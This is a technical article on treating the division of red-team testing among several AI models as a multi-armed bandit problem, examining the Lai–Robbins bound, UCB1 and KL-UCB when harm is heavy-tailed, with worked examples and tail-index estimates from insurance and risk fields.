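# Dividing red-team effort among AI models when harm is heavy-tailed: do UCB sampling and the Lai–Robbins bound still apply?

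## Red-teaming several models as a bandit problem

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it under controlled conditions to learn what harm it can do. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often with its developers' help. Testers write prompts, or have another program write them, to draw out dangerous instructions or damaging actions, and then score the model's output. Many people use the word for any kind of AI testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objects to this because red-teaming is only one phase of a larger process. The narrow sense is the useful one for deciding how to divide a test budget. Here, one test, or *episode*, is one attempt on one model and ends with one number for the harm.

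A red team often has several models to choose from. Developers save copies of a model ("snapshots") during training and keep variants with and without safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes evaluations of multiple snapshots, including a "helpful-only" one without harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic also engages outside testers to try different iterations. A company buying a model, or a regulator watching a market, has products from several developers to compare.

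Episodes, however, are scarce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rare harms make the shortage worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model does harm in 1% of episodes, it takes 299 episodes to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives 2,995 episodes per model.

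*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving every model the same number of evaluations wastes budget on models that are clearly out of contention. The paper studies human evaluation of translation systems, where each judgement takes an annotator's time, and uses the scores so far to choose which system to evaluate next. Using this method to allocate red-team episodes is difficult mainly because harm has no upper limit, whereas the translation scores lie between 0 and 1.

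### Arms, history and regret

Statisticians call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, and each coin spent learning about one machine can't be spent on the others. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933, before it had this name, with clinical trials in mind.

Suppose there are $K$ *arms*, one for each candidate model or version. Arm $a$ has a harm distribution $\nu_a$, which the red team does not know. In episode $t$ the team picks an arm $I_t$ and observes one harm value $X_t \ge 0$, a fresh draw from that arm's distribution, independent of everything before it. The *history* is the list of arms and harm values so far:

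$$H_{t-1} = (I_1, X_1, \dots, I_{t-1}, X_{t-1}).$$

A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next arm based on the history. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the team has tested arm $a$ after $T$ episodes. These counts add up to $T$.

Each arm is a model together with a fixed way of attacking and scoring it, because a model by itself has no harm distribution. Kaur points out that an observed harm rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and how prompts are sampled, as well as on the model. If the team switches to a better attack halfway through, its earlier data come from a different arm.

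To call one arm the best, the team needs a score for each. The classical choice is the mean, $\mu_a$. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean among the arms, and let $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ be the *gap* of arm $a$. The *regret* of a policy is its expected total shortfall against a team that tests the best arm every time. As Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, write it, regret is a sum over arms of gap times expected number of pulls:

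$$R_T = \sum_{a=1}^{K} \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

Suppose two models do harm in 2% and 1% of episodes and every harm counts as 1, so the gap is 0.01. A team that splits 10,000 episodes equally spends 5,000 on the milder model, so its regret is 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. On average it finds 150 harms, while 10,000 episodes on the worse model would have turned up 200. The team can't change the gaps between models, so it can lower its regret only by testing the milder models less often, but it has to test them sometimes to find out that they are milder.

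The means subtracted in $\Delta_a$ must be finite. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) therefore assumes that every arm has a finite mean, even though it studies heavy-tailed distributions.

### Searching for the most harmful model or the safest

A red team may conduct a *search for the most harmful model* or a *search for the safest model*. In the first, the best arm has the highest harm score. This search suits a developer with engineers ready to repair whatever the testers find, or a regulator that can investigate only one product closely. In the second, the best arm has the lowest harm score, and the gap becomes $\mu_a$ minus the lowest mean. This search suits a developer that must pick one snapshot to release, or a hospital that must pick one supplier.

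Regret adds up what happens during testing, but a red team usually cares about what it knows afterwards, so it isn't obvious that regret matters here. There is a decent argument that it does when the target is the most harmful model. The developer can repair each harm the team finds, so each find has value as it comes in. Evaluators do work this way: the UK's AI Security Institute helps developers find and fix vulnerabilities, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each episode also takes money and time, and the team could use an episode on a mild model to find worse harms elsewhere. The argument assumes that a find is worth its harm value, which is doubtful when the hundredth find is the same flaw as the first.

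The case for using regret is weaker when the goal is to find the safest model. If the tests run in a sandbox, a harmful output hurts nobody, so a team can spend most of its episodes on bad models as long as it names the right one at the end. This is *best-arm identification*, a separate problem with its own theory, and Zouhar and colleagues chose it for their translation systems. Regret becomes the right measure when the episodes themselves can do damage, for example in a pilot with real users, where each episode on a worse model adds to the expected harm.

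When harm scores are bounded between 0 and 1, replacing each harm $x$ by $1-x$ turns the search for the most harmful model into the search for the safest. Rare, enormous harms break this symmetry. A short run of tests will usually miss them, so the model looks safer than it is. That error can lead a team to stop testing the most harmful model too early, or to choose the wrong model as the safest.

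### Heavy tails, quantiles and CVaR

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large values turn up too often for any exponential bound on the tail to hold. Agrawal and colleagues use the equivalent condition that the moment-generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ is infinite for every $\theta > 0$.

The standard example is the *Pareto distribution*. With scale 1, meaning that the smallest possible value is 1, the chance of exceeding a level $x \ge 1$ is

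$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the *tail index*, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. A Pareto variable with $\alpha = 2$ and mean 2 exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. For an exponential variable with the same mean, the probability is about 2 in $10^{22}$. Under a Pareto law, harms ten times larger are $10^{\alpha}$ times rarer, so they are 100 times rarer at $\alpha = 2$ but only about 5 times rarer at $\alpha = 0.7$.

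The mean of this distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha > 1$, so it is 2 at $\alpha = 2$ and 11 at $\alpha = 1.1$. When $\alpha \le 1$, the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates an infinite mean with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the mean, and there are infinitely many prizes, so the mean is infinite. Yet every payout is finite, and few people would pay more than 20 dollars for a ticket.

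Chen and Wang accept that real damage always has some ceiling, which would make its mean finite. They still defend infinite-mean models because these often fit loss data better, sample averages need not settle down as data accumulate, and an artificial cap can give varying or even misleading answers.

The mean may be the wrong score even when it exists. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the examples of clinical trials and investment portfolios, where the mean fails to capture the merits of a drug or portfolio because it does not show how large the losses are in bad outcomes. A *risk functional* is a rule that turns a whole harm distribution into one score. The mean is one example, and two others matter for red-teaming.

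The *quantile*, which financial firms call value-at-risk or VaR, is the harm level that an episode exceeds with a stated small probability. For the Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 2$, the 1% quantile is 10, because $10^{-2} = 0.01$.

*CVaR* (conditional value-at-risk) is the average harm in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. It is also called "expected shortfall" or "superquantile" (*A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2023). For a Pareto tail with $\alpha > 1$, it is the quantile times $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. Charpentier and Flachaire derive this and other formulas for insurance losses in *Pareto models for risk management* (2019). At $\alpha = 2$, the worst 1% of cases have an average harm of 20.

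When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the quantile is still finite, but CVaR is infinite at every level because it averages over the tail. At $\alpha = 0.7$, for example, the 1% quantile is about 720.

### Models A, B and C

A red team has $T = 10{,}000$ episodes to divide among three candidate models. It measures harm in a common unit, with 1 as the smallest harm that counts.

- Model A does harm in 1 episode in 1,000. The severity is Pareto with scale 1 and $\alpha = 0.7$.
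- Model B does harm in 1 episode in 100. The severity is Pareto with scale 1 and $\alpha = 0.9$.
- Model C does harm in 1 episode in 50, and the loss is always 1.

All other episodes have harm 0. The team knows none of these numbers.

For A and B, only a share $q$ of episodes has a Pareto severity, so an episode exceeds $x$ with probability $q\,x^{-\alpha}$. Each model therefore exceeds the level $(qt)^{1/\alpha}$ on average once in $t$ episodes, as Charpentier and Flachaire derive for the case where only the top share of losses is Pareto.

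| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Mean harm per episode | infinite | infinite | 0.02 |
| Level exceeded once in 10,000 episodes | 27 | 167 | none above 1 |
| Level exceeded once in 10 million episodes | about 518,000 | about 359,000 | none above 1 |

Ranked by frequency of harm, C is the worst model and A the safest. Ranked by mean harm, C is the safest because its mean is finite, while A and B tie because both their means are infinite. Ranked by worst case, A is the worst in the long run because its tail is the heaviest, followed by B and then C.

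A and B are equally likely to produce a harm above 100,000. B is more likely to exceed any lower threshold, and A is more likely to exceed any higher one. But the chance that 10,000 episodes on either model produce any harm above 100,000 is about 0.3%. So although A is worse in the long run, the red team will almost certainly finish without seeing the harms that make it so. In the episodes the team does run, B will look worse by frequency and will usually have produced the largest harm as well.

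Capping harm doesn't settle whether A or B is worse either. If the team counts any harm above one million as one million, the mean harm is 0.21 for A and 0.31 for B, so B is worse. With a cap of one billion, the means are 1.67 for A and 0.70 for B, so A is worse. The data from 10,000 episodes would look the same in nearly every run whichever cap the team chose, so the choice of cap determines the ranking.

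After 100 episodes on each model, there is a 90% chance that A has shown no harm and an 87% chance that C has shown some, so a policy that follows the averages would usually treat A as the safest candidate.

Regret based on mean harm gives the team no guidance here. In the search for the safest model, C is the best arm and the gaps for A and B are infinite, so any policy that tests A or B even once has infinite regret. But no policy can learn that C is the safest without such a test. In the search for the most harmful model, the gap between A and B is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

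Classical bandit theory gives the team a lower bound on regret and a simple rule that comes close to it. The Lai–Robbins bound of 1985 applies to any policy that does reasonably well on a whole class of problems. It depends on KL divergence, which measures how fast samples from one distribution show that they do not come from another. The rule is UCB, for *upper confidence bound*. In the form that Bubeck and colleagues describe, the team adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean and tests the arm with the highest total. The usual margins assume light tails, and with heavier tails the ordinary average needs a much wider margin.

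Does the lower bound still hold, and is it still useful, when harms are like those of Models A and B, or when the score is a quantile or CVaR instead of the mean? Does a team that follows UCB on such data still end up testing the right model?

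## The Lai–Robbins bound and UCB for bounded scores

Suppose the red team scores each episode 1 if it did harm and 0 if it didn't, regardless of how bad the harm was. Each model's mean score is then its harm rate: 0.1% for Model A, 1% for Model B and 2% for Model C. Ignoring severity removes the infinite means. The red team is looking for the most harmful model, so C is the best arm, and the gaps are 0.019 for A and 0.01 for B. Bandit theory's most exact results are for bounded scores like these.

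The team still has to learn from the data that C is the best arm. After a few hundred tests B will probably look milder than C, but that could be luck. The Lai–Robbins bound concerns how many tests of B the team must run before it can mostly stop testing B, which depends on how quickly the data rule out luck.

### KL divergence

Take two hypotheses about Model B, a harm rate of 1% and a harm rate of 2%. A harmless episode has probability 0.99 if the rate is 1% and 0.98 if it is 2%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by about 1.01. A harmful episode halves those odds. If the true rate is 1%, the harmless episodes win out, and the logarithm of the odds grows by 0.0031 per episode on average. That average is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the 1% distribution to the 2% one. In general,

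$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\nu') = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\nu}\left[\ln \frac{d\nu}{d\nu'}(X)\right],$$

where the fraction is the probability (or density) of the observed value under $\nu$ divided by its probability under $\nu'$. For 0-or-1 scores with harm rates $p$ and $q$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. For example, it is 0.0031 from 1% to 2% and 0.0039 from 2% to 1%. It is infinite if $\nu$ can produce a range of values that $\nu'$ rules out, because observing one such value proves that the data did not come from $\nu'$.

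Starting from even odds, the team needs on average about $\ln(10{,}000)/0.0031 \approx 2{,}950$ tests of B to reach odds of 10,000 to 1 against a 2% rate. Model A needs only about 570 tests because its divergence from a 2% model is larger, at 0.0162.

### The bound

A team that tested only C from the first episode would have zero regret here, but large regret if another model were the most harmful. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) excludes such lucky guesses by considering only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, whatever the unknown parameters are. Such a rule is now usually called a *consistent policy*, although Lai and Robbins used "consistent" for a weaker property.

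For a consistent policy and any suboptimal arm $a$, the bound is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

The quantity in the denominator is the smallest KL divergence from the arm's true distribution to a distribution that would make it the best arm:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*) = \inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu') : \nu'\in\mathcal{D},\ \text{mean of } \nu' > \mu^*\}.$$

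Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the class of distributions that the team considers possible. A larger class has more candidates for $\nu'$, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ can only get smaller and the required number of tests can only go up. Multiplying each arm's pulls by its gap and adding up gives the bound on regret:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

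Lai and Robbins proved this for families with one unknown parameter, such as 0-or-1 scores, Poisson counts or normal scores with a known variance. In their examples, each mean belongs to exactly one distribution, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is the divergence from the weak arm to the best one. Burnetas and Katehakis introduced $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ in 1996 to handle several unknown parameters. In *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz removed the remaining technical conditions, and their version holds for any class of distributions with well-defined means.

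### Why a consistent policy needs log T tests

*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (Cappé, Garivier and colleagues, 2012) gives a heuristic argument for why the logarithm appears. Suppose the team drops B after $n$ tests. If B's true rate were slightly above 2%, the chance of getting data that look like those from a 1% model would be roughly $e^{-0.0031n}$. Dropping the best arm by mistake can cause a loss proportional to $T$. The chance of this mistake must therefore be at most about $1/T$, so $n$ must be at least about $\ln T/0.0031$.

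A real policy reallocates its tests as data arrive, rather than dropping arms at a fixed point, so the proof has to cover every way of reallocating them. Garivier and colleagues do this by comparing the same policy under two different sets of score distributions.

For a suboptimal arm $a$, we can imagine a second world in which arm $a$ has a different distribution $\nu'_a$ from the class, with a mean above $\mu^*$. Every other arm is unchanged, so arm $a$ is the best arm in this second world. The policy's behavior depends only on the history, so it can differ between the two worlds only to the extent that their histories differ.

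Only episodes on arm $a$ help distinguish the two worlds, because the other arms behave identically in both. Each episode on arm $a$ contributes $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)$ on average, so the divergence between the two distributions of the whole history is exactly $\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)$.

Now compress the history into one number between 0 and 1, the share of episodes that went to arm $a$. A summary can't separate the worlds better than the full history does (the *data-processing inequality*), so

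$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a) \ge \mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{T},\ \frac{\mathbb{E}'[N_a(T)]}{T}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}'$ is the average in the invented world.

Consistency fixes both shares on the right. In the real world arm $a$ is suboptimal, so its share tends to 0. In the invented world it is the best arm, and all the others together get fewer than $T^{\varepsilon}$ tests once $T$ is large, for any $\varepsilon>0$ one cares to choose. The share of arm $a$ there is at least $1-T^{\varepsilon-1}$. Since

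$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y)\ge(1-x)\ln\frac{1}{1-y}-\ln 2,$$

the right-hand side is at least about $(1-\varepsilon)\ln T$. Dividing by $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)$, letting $\varepsilon$ go to 0 and choosing the $\nu'_a$ with the smallest divergence gives the bound.

The logarithm comes from consistency, which requires the policy to test arm $a$ almost never in one world and almost always in the other. Distinguishing the two worlds takes about $\ln T$ units of evidence.

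The original proof by Lai and Robbins compares the likelihood of the data in the two worlds. It shows that the probability that arm $a$ gets fewer than, say, 99% of $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ tests tends to zero, which is slightly stronger than a bound on the average. A consistent policy therefore can't reach the required average by testing arm $a$ heavily in a few runs and skipping it in the others.

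### What the proof assumes

The steps above depend on these assumptions:

- Draws are independent. Each test of an arm is a fresh draw, which is why the information from separate tests adds up.
- Distributions are fixed. An arm behaves in episode 9,000 as it did in episode 1, so every test of it bears on the same question.
- The team can state a class of possible distributions, all with finite means. The arms must also be free to vary separately, because the invented world changes one and leaves the rest alone.
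- $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is above zero. Otherwise some distribution in the class has a higher mean than the best arm and is almost impossible to tell from arm $a$, and no multiple of $\ln T$ tests is enough. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this happens when the class has no restrictions at all.
- The objective is additive. Regret is a sum over episodes of differences between means, so a bound on pulls becomes a bound on regret.
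- The policy is consistent on the whole class. El Alaoui (2011) and co-authors show that a logarithmic bound no longer exists under the looser requirement of Hannan consistency, by which only the regret per episode has to vanish.

A narrower class can also make the bound trivial. If the team knew that no model's harm rate could exceed 2%, no allowed distribution for B would make it better than C. $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ would then be infinite by convention, and the bound would set no minimum on testing B. Lai and Robbins avoid this case by assuming that a slightly better parameter value always exists.

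With 0-or-1 scores, the natural class is every harm rate strictly between 0 and 1. Its means are finite and its $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is positive, so two of the assumptions hold automatically. Whether the episodes are independent and the models stay the same depends on how the red team runs the tests.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

Lai and Robbins also built rules that reach their bound. Each rule's leader is the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with a reasonable share of the tests. The arms take turns as challengers, and a challenger gets the next test only if an upper confidence bound on its mean reaches the leader's estimate. In 1987, Lai published the first policy that ranks all arms by an upper confidence bound, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

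These early confidence bounds are generally hard to compute because they use the entire sequence of scores from an arm. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proposed UCB1, a rule that needs only each arm's average score and number of tests. It works for any scores between 0 and 1.

UCB1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 have mean $\mu$, then the probability that their average falls short of $\mu$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$, and the same limit applies to overshooting. To make this probability $t^{-4}$ in episode $t$, set $2nc^2 = 4\ln t$, which gives $c=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. Adding this margin to the arm's average $\hat\mu_a$ gives its index,

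$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

and the team tests the arm with the highest index. An arm can earn a test through a high average or through having had few tests so far. The margin also grows slowly with $t$, so the team eventually returns to every arm. The derivation needs scores with fixed limits, and heavy-tailed scores call for more robust indices.

The guarantee follows quickly. Suppose arm $a$ has already had $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ tests, so that its margin is at most half the gap. If the averages of arm $a$ and the best arm are both within their margins of the truth, the index of $a$ is at most $\mu_a+\Delta_a=\mu^*$ and the index of the best arm is at least $\mu^*$. UCB1 can then prefer $a$ only when one of the two averages is off by more than its margin. Each such error has probability at most $t^{-4}$ for given numbers of tests. Adding these probabilities over all possible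 numbers and all episodes gives at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3 tests. Auer and colleagues thus obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

at every $T$, with no limit involved. They also note that full independence isn't necessary here. It is enough that the expected next score of an arm, given its earlier scores, is always $\mu_a$.

UCB1 matches the order of the Lai–Robbins bound, $\ln T$, but has a larger constant. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, implies that for 0-or-1 scores the Lai–Robbins constant is at most $1/(2\Delta_a^2)$, a sixteenth of UCB1's. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) shows that a tuned version of UCB with a smaller margin, roughly $\sqrt{\ln t/(2N_a)}$, reaches $1/(2\Delta_a^2)$.

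Even the tuned version is poor for rare harms, because Pinsker's inequality is very loose when $p$ and $q$ are small. For Model B, $2\Delta^2$ is 0.0002 and the true divergence is 0.0031, which adds another factor of about 16. Altogether, UCB1's constant for B is about 250 times the Lai–Robbins constant.

Hoeffding's inequality covers every score between 0 and 1, including a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4. Scores with a harm rate of 2% have a variance of about 0.02, so UCB1's margin is much wider than their averages need. Auer and colleagues tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that estimates each arm's variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a guarantee for it.

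### KL-UCB

Garivier and Cappé went further and put KL divergence into the index. In their rule, KL-UCB, the index of an arm is the highest mean that its data have not yet ruled out:

$$U_a(t)=\max\{q\in[0,1] : N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le \ln t + c\ln\ln t\}.$$

The proofs use $c=3$, and the paper recommends $c=0$ in practice. Replacing $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ by $2(p-q)^2$ turns this rule back into the tuned UCB.

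Suppose a model has shown no harm in 1,000 tests by episode 10,000. UCB1 gives it an index of 0.136, as if a harm rate of 13.6% were still plausible, while KL-UCB with $c=0$ gives it 0.0092. Bringing the index below 2% would take about 46,000 harmless tests under UCB1 and 456 under KL-UCB.

Garivier and Cappé prove that, for any scores between 0 and 1, KL-UCB tests a suboptimal arm at most $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ times in expectation, to leading order. When every score is 0 or 1, this equals the Lai–Robbins lower bound, so KL-UCB attains that bound, while UCB1 doesn't. In their simulations, KL-UCB was the only rule that always beat basic UCB.

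KL-UCB can be improved on when scores are graded. If testers can score a harm 0.3 or 0.7, the average no longer describes the whole distribution, and KL-UCB discards information because it uses only the average. If a model scores exactly 0.01 in every episode, an alternative distribution on scores between 0 and 1 must move at least 1% of the probability elsewhere to raise the mean above 0.02. $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is therefore 0.0102, compared with 0.0031 for a model that scores 1 in 1% of episodes, and the bound falls from 2,950 tests to about 910.

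The empirical KL-UCB rule uses this by comparing the whole observed distribution with the alternatives. Cappé and colleagues proved that the rule attains the bound when scores take finitely many values, and conjectured that it does so for all scores between 0 and 1. Agrawal and colleagues later proved the conjecture.

### How 10,000 tests divide among A, B and C

With $T=10{,}000$ and 0-or-1 scores, the leading terms for the two suboptimal arms are as follows.

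| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to Model C | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence to Model C | 0.0162 | 0.0031 |
| Lai–Robbins bound, $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ | about 570 tests | about 2,950 tests |
| Tuned UCB, $\ln T/(2\Delta^2)$ | about 12,800 tests | about 46,100 tests |
| UCB1, $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ | about 204,000 tests | about 737,000 tests |

Both UCB guarantees exceed the whole budget of 10,000 tests, so they can't be used to predict how a team would fare. If every average sat exactly at its true value, UCB1 would give about 2,560 tests to A, 3,200 to B and 4,240 to C. This is fairly close to an equal split because UCB1's margins are still several times larger than the gaps after a few thousand tests. KL-UCB with $c=0$ would give about 400 to A, 1,250 to B and 8,350 to C. UCB1 would find about 119 harms and KL-UCB about 180, compared with 103 for an equal split and 200 for testing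 only C.

Judged by regret, KL-UCB is clearly the better rule, but it gives the fewest tests to A, the model with the heaviest tail. Even with the 570 tests given by the Lai–Robbins formula, the team should expect only 0.57 harms from A, and there is a 57% chance that it would see none and so have no data on how severe A's harms are. With a policy that spreads tests more wastefully, such as UCB1, the team would see two or three harms from A.

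This isn't a fault in KL-UCB, because the team asked for the highest harm rate, and A's rate is so low that a few hundred tests are enough to rule it out. If the team were looking for the safest model instead, the same scores would make A the best arm, and the formula would leave about 9,120 tests for A, 655 for B and 224 for C. The team would then see about nine harms from A and count each as 1.

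### The bound is a statement about the limit

KL-UCB's 400 and 1,250 tests are fewer than the 570 and 2,950 that the lower bound seems to require. This doesn't violate the bound, which applies to the ratio of tests to $\ln T$ as $T$ goes to infinity. At any particular $T$, a consistent policy may run fewer tests.

The inequality behind the proof does hold at finite $T$, and it requires far fewer tests. Suppose the team wants a policy that would give B at least 8,000 of the 10,000 tests if B's harm rate were 3%. The divergence from 1% to 3% is 0.0092, so the inequality requires only about 160 tests of B if its rate is actually 1%. The figure of 2,950 comes from dropping every term that grows more slowly than $\ln T$, but those terms are large when $\ln T$ is only 9.2.

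Garivier and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, similar to rates of harm. They used Thompson sampling, which tests each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best given the data. Regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the Lai–Robbins curve unless $T$ was extremely large. They describe an early phase in which all arms get about equal numbers of tests, a transition, and a final phase of logarithmic growth that applications may never reach. Few red teams would run enough tests to reach that final phase when harms are this rare.

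The bound and the guarantees also concern averages over many hypothetical runs, but a red team has only one. Garivier and Cappé explain that a run goes wrong when the best arm scores poorly at first. The policy then switches to another arm and rarely samples the best one, so its low estimate is slow to correct. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) presents a lower limit on how often this must happen to any policy that attains the Lai–Robbins bound. For 0-or-1 scores and Model B, the paper's formula implies that, for large $T$, the chance of spending more than $x$ tests on B falls no faster than about $x^{-2}$. The regret of an optimal policy therefore has a power-law tail, even though no score exceeds 1.

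## How heavy-tailed harm is, and what a red team observes

Counting every harm as 1 keeps the means finite, but it gives a leaked password the same score as a crippled hospital network. Red-team episodes rarely show how severe a harm would be, so a team that wants its scores to reflect severity usually has to get that information elsewhere.

### Scores and losses

Most episodes end with a judge, human or automated, grading the model's answer. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, uses the formula

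$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}.$$

Here $H_q$ is the severity level of the request, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. $E$ and $N$, each from 1 to 4, measure how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. The score is therefore 0 after a refusal and between 0.25 and 5 otherwise. Because it is bounded, the score cannot be heavy-tailed, and dividing it by 5 puts it between 0 and 1, where KL-UCB and its guarantees apply. The severity level is also a property of the request, so the testers know it before the model answers and learn nothing about it from the episode.

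The real-world loss from an answer has no such ceiling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy, and a lawsuit over false claims by Google's AI search feature. Those claims cost the solar company Wolf River Electric tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Both outputs were false statements to members of the public, and a judge reading only the text would have had little reason to give them very different scores. The losses differed because of who read the statements and what those readers did next.

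The phrase "tail risk" can make this difference easy to miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to mean a small probability that a model produces a harmful output. That probability corresponds to $q$, the share of harmful episodes for Models A and B, and it can be one in a million without any loss being large. It is hard to measure, since the paper finds that rewording a query while keeping its meaning can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. The tail index $\alpha$ concerns the size of the loss once harm has occurred.

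### How severity gets into the numbers

Risk models for AI usually multiply a frequency, a probability and a severity. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the expected harm per success. Red-team episodes bear mainly on $P$. The number of attempts depends on the attackers and on how the developer releases the model, and $h$ has to come from past losses or expert judgement. In their main cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise $N$ and $P$ but hold $h$ fixed. For biological attacks they find the evidence too thin to support a figure.

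Since $h$ is a mean, the formula works only if that mean is finite, which it is not when severity is Pareto with $\alpha \le 1$. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range, then fit a bounded distribution with mean $(a+4m+b)/6$, where $a$ and $b$ are the bounds and $m$ is the most likely value. This mean is finite whatever the experts believe about extremes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably understate total risk when tails are fat, because the estimates capture uncertainty about the mean but not the spread of individual losses. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

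A red team that wants a loss for each episode could assign a fixed amount to each kind of harmful answer, but then no harm value can exceed the largest amount on its list. It could instead draw a random loss from a severity model whenever an attack succeeds. This produces heavy-tailed data, but the team chose the tail itself, and the draws add noise without adding information about the model under test. Either way, the bandit policy doesn't receive a draw from the real loss distribution. It would receive one in a pilot with real users, where an episode can end in actual damage. Models A and B return their losses directly, so they describe such a pilot, or an idealised red team that could observe the loss each answer eventually causes.

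For ranking models, severity sometimes doesn't matter at all. Suppose that all candidates share one severity distribution and differ only in how often they do harm. If $S(x)$ is the chance that a harm exceeds $x$, then

$$P(X_a > x) = q_a\,S(x),$$

and the model with the highest $q_a$ is the worst at every level $x$. It stays the worst under any cap and has the highest quantiles. The team can score episodes 0 or 1 and use KL-UCB even if the mean loss is infinite. A fixed $h$ for one kind of attack amounts to this case.

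Severity matters when models fail in different ways, for example if one often leaks minor secrets and another occasionally helps an attacker take down a network. The heaviest tail then dominates, so if any kind of harm a model can cause has $\alpha \le 1$, the model's mean harm is infinite, however rare that kind is.

### Tail indices from other fields

Nobody has published a tail index measured on losses caused by AI. The closest evidence comes from fields with longer loss records, and Chen and Wang collect many tail index estimates from these fields in their review.

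| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

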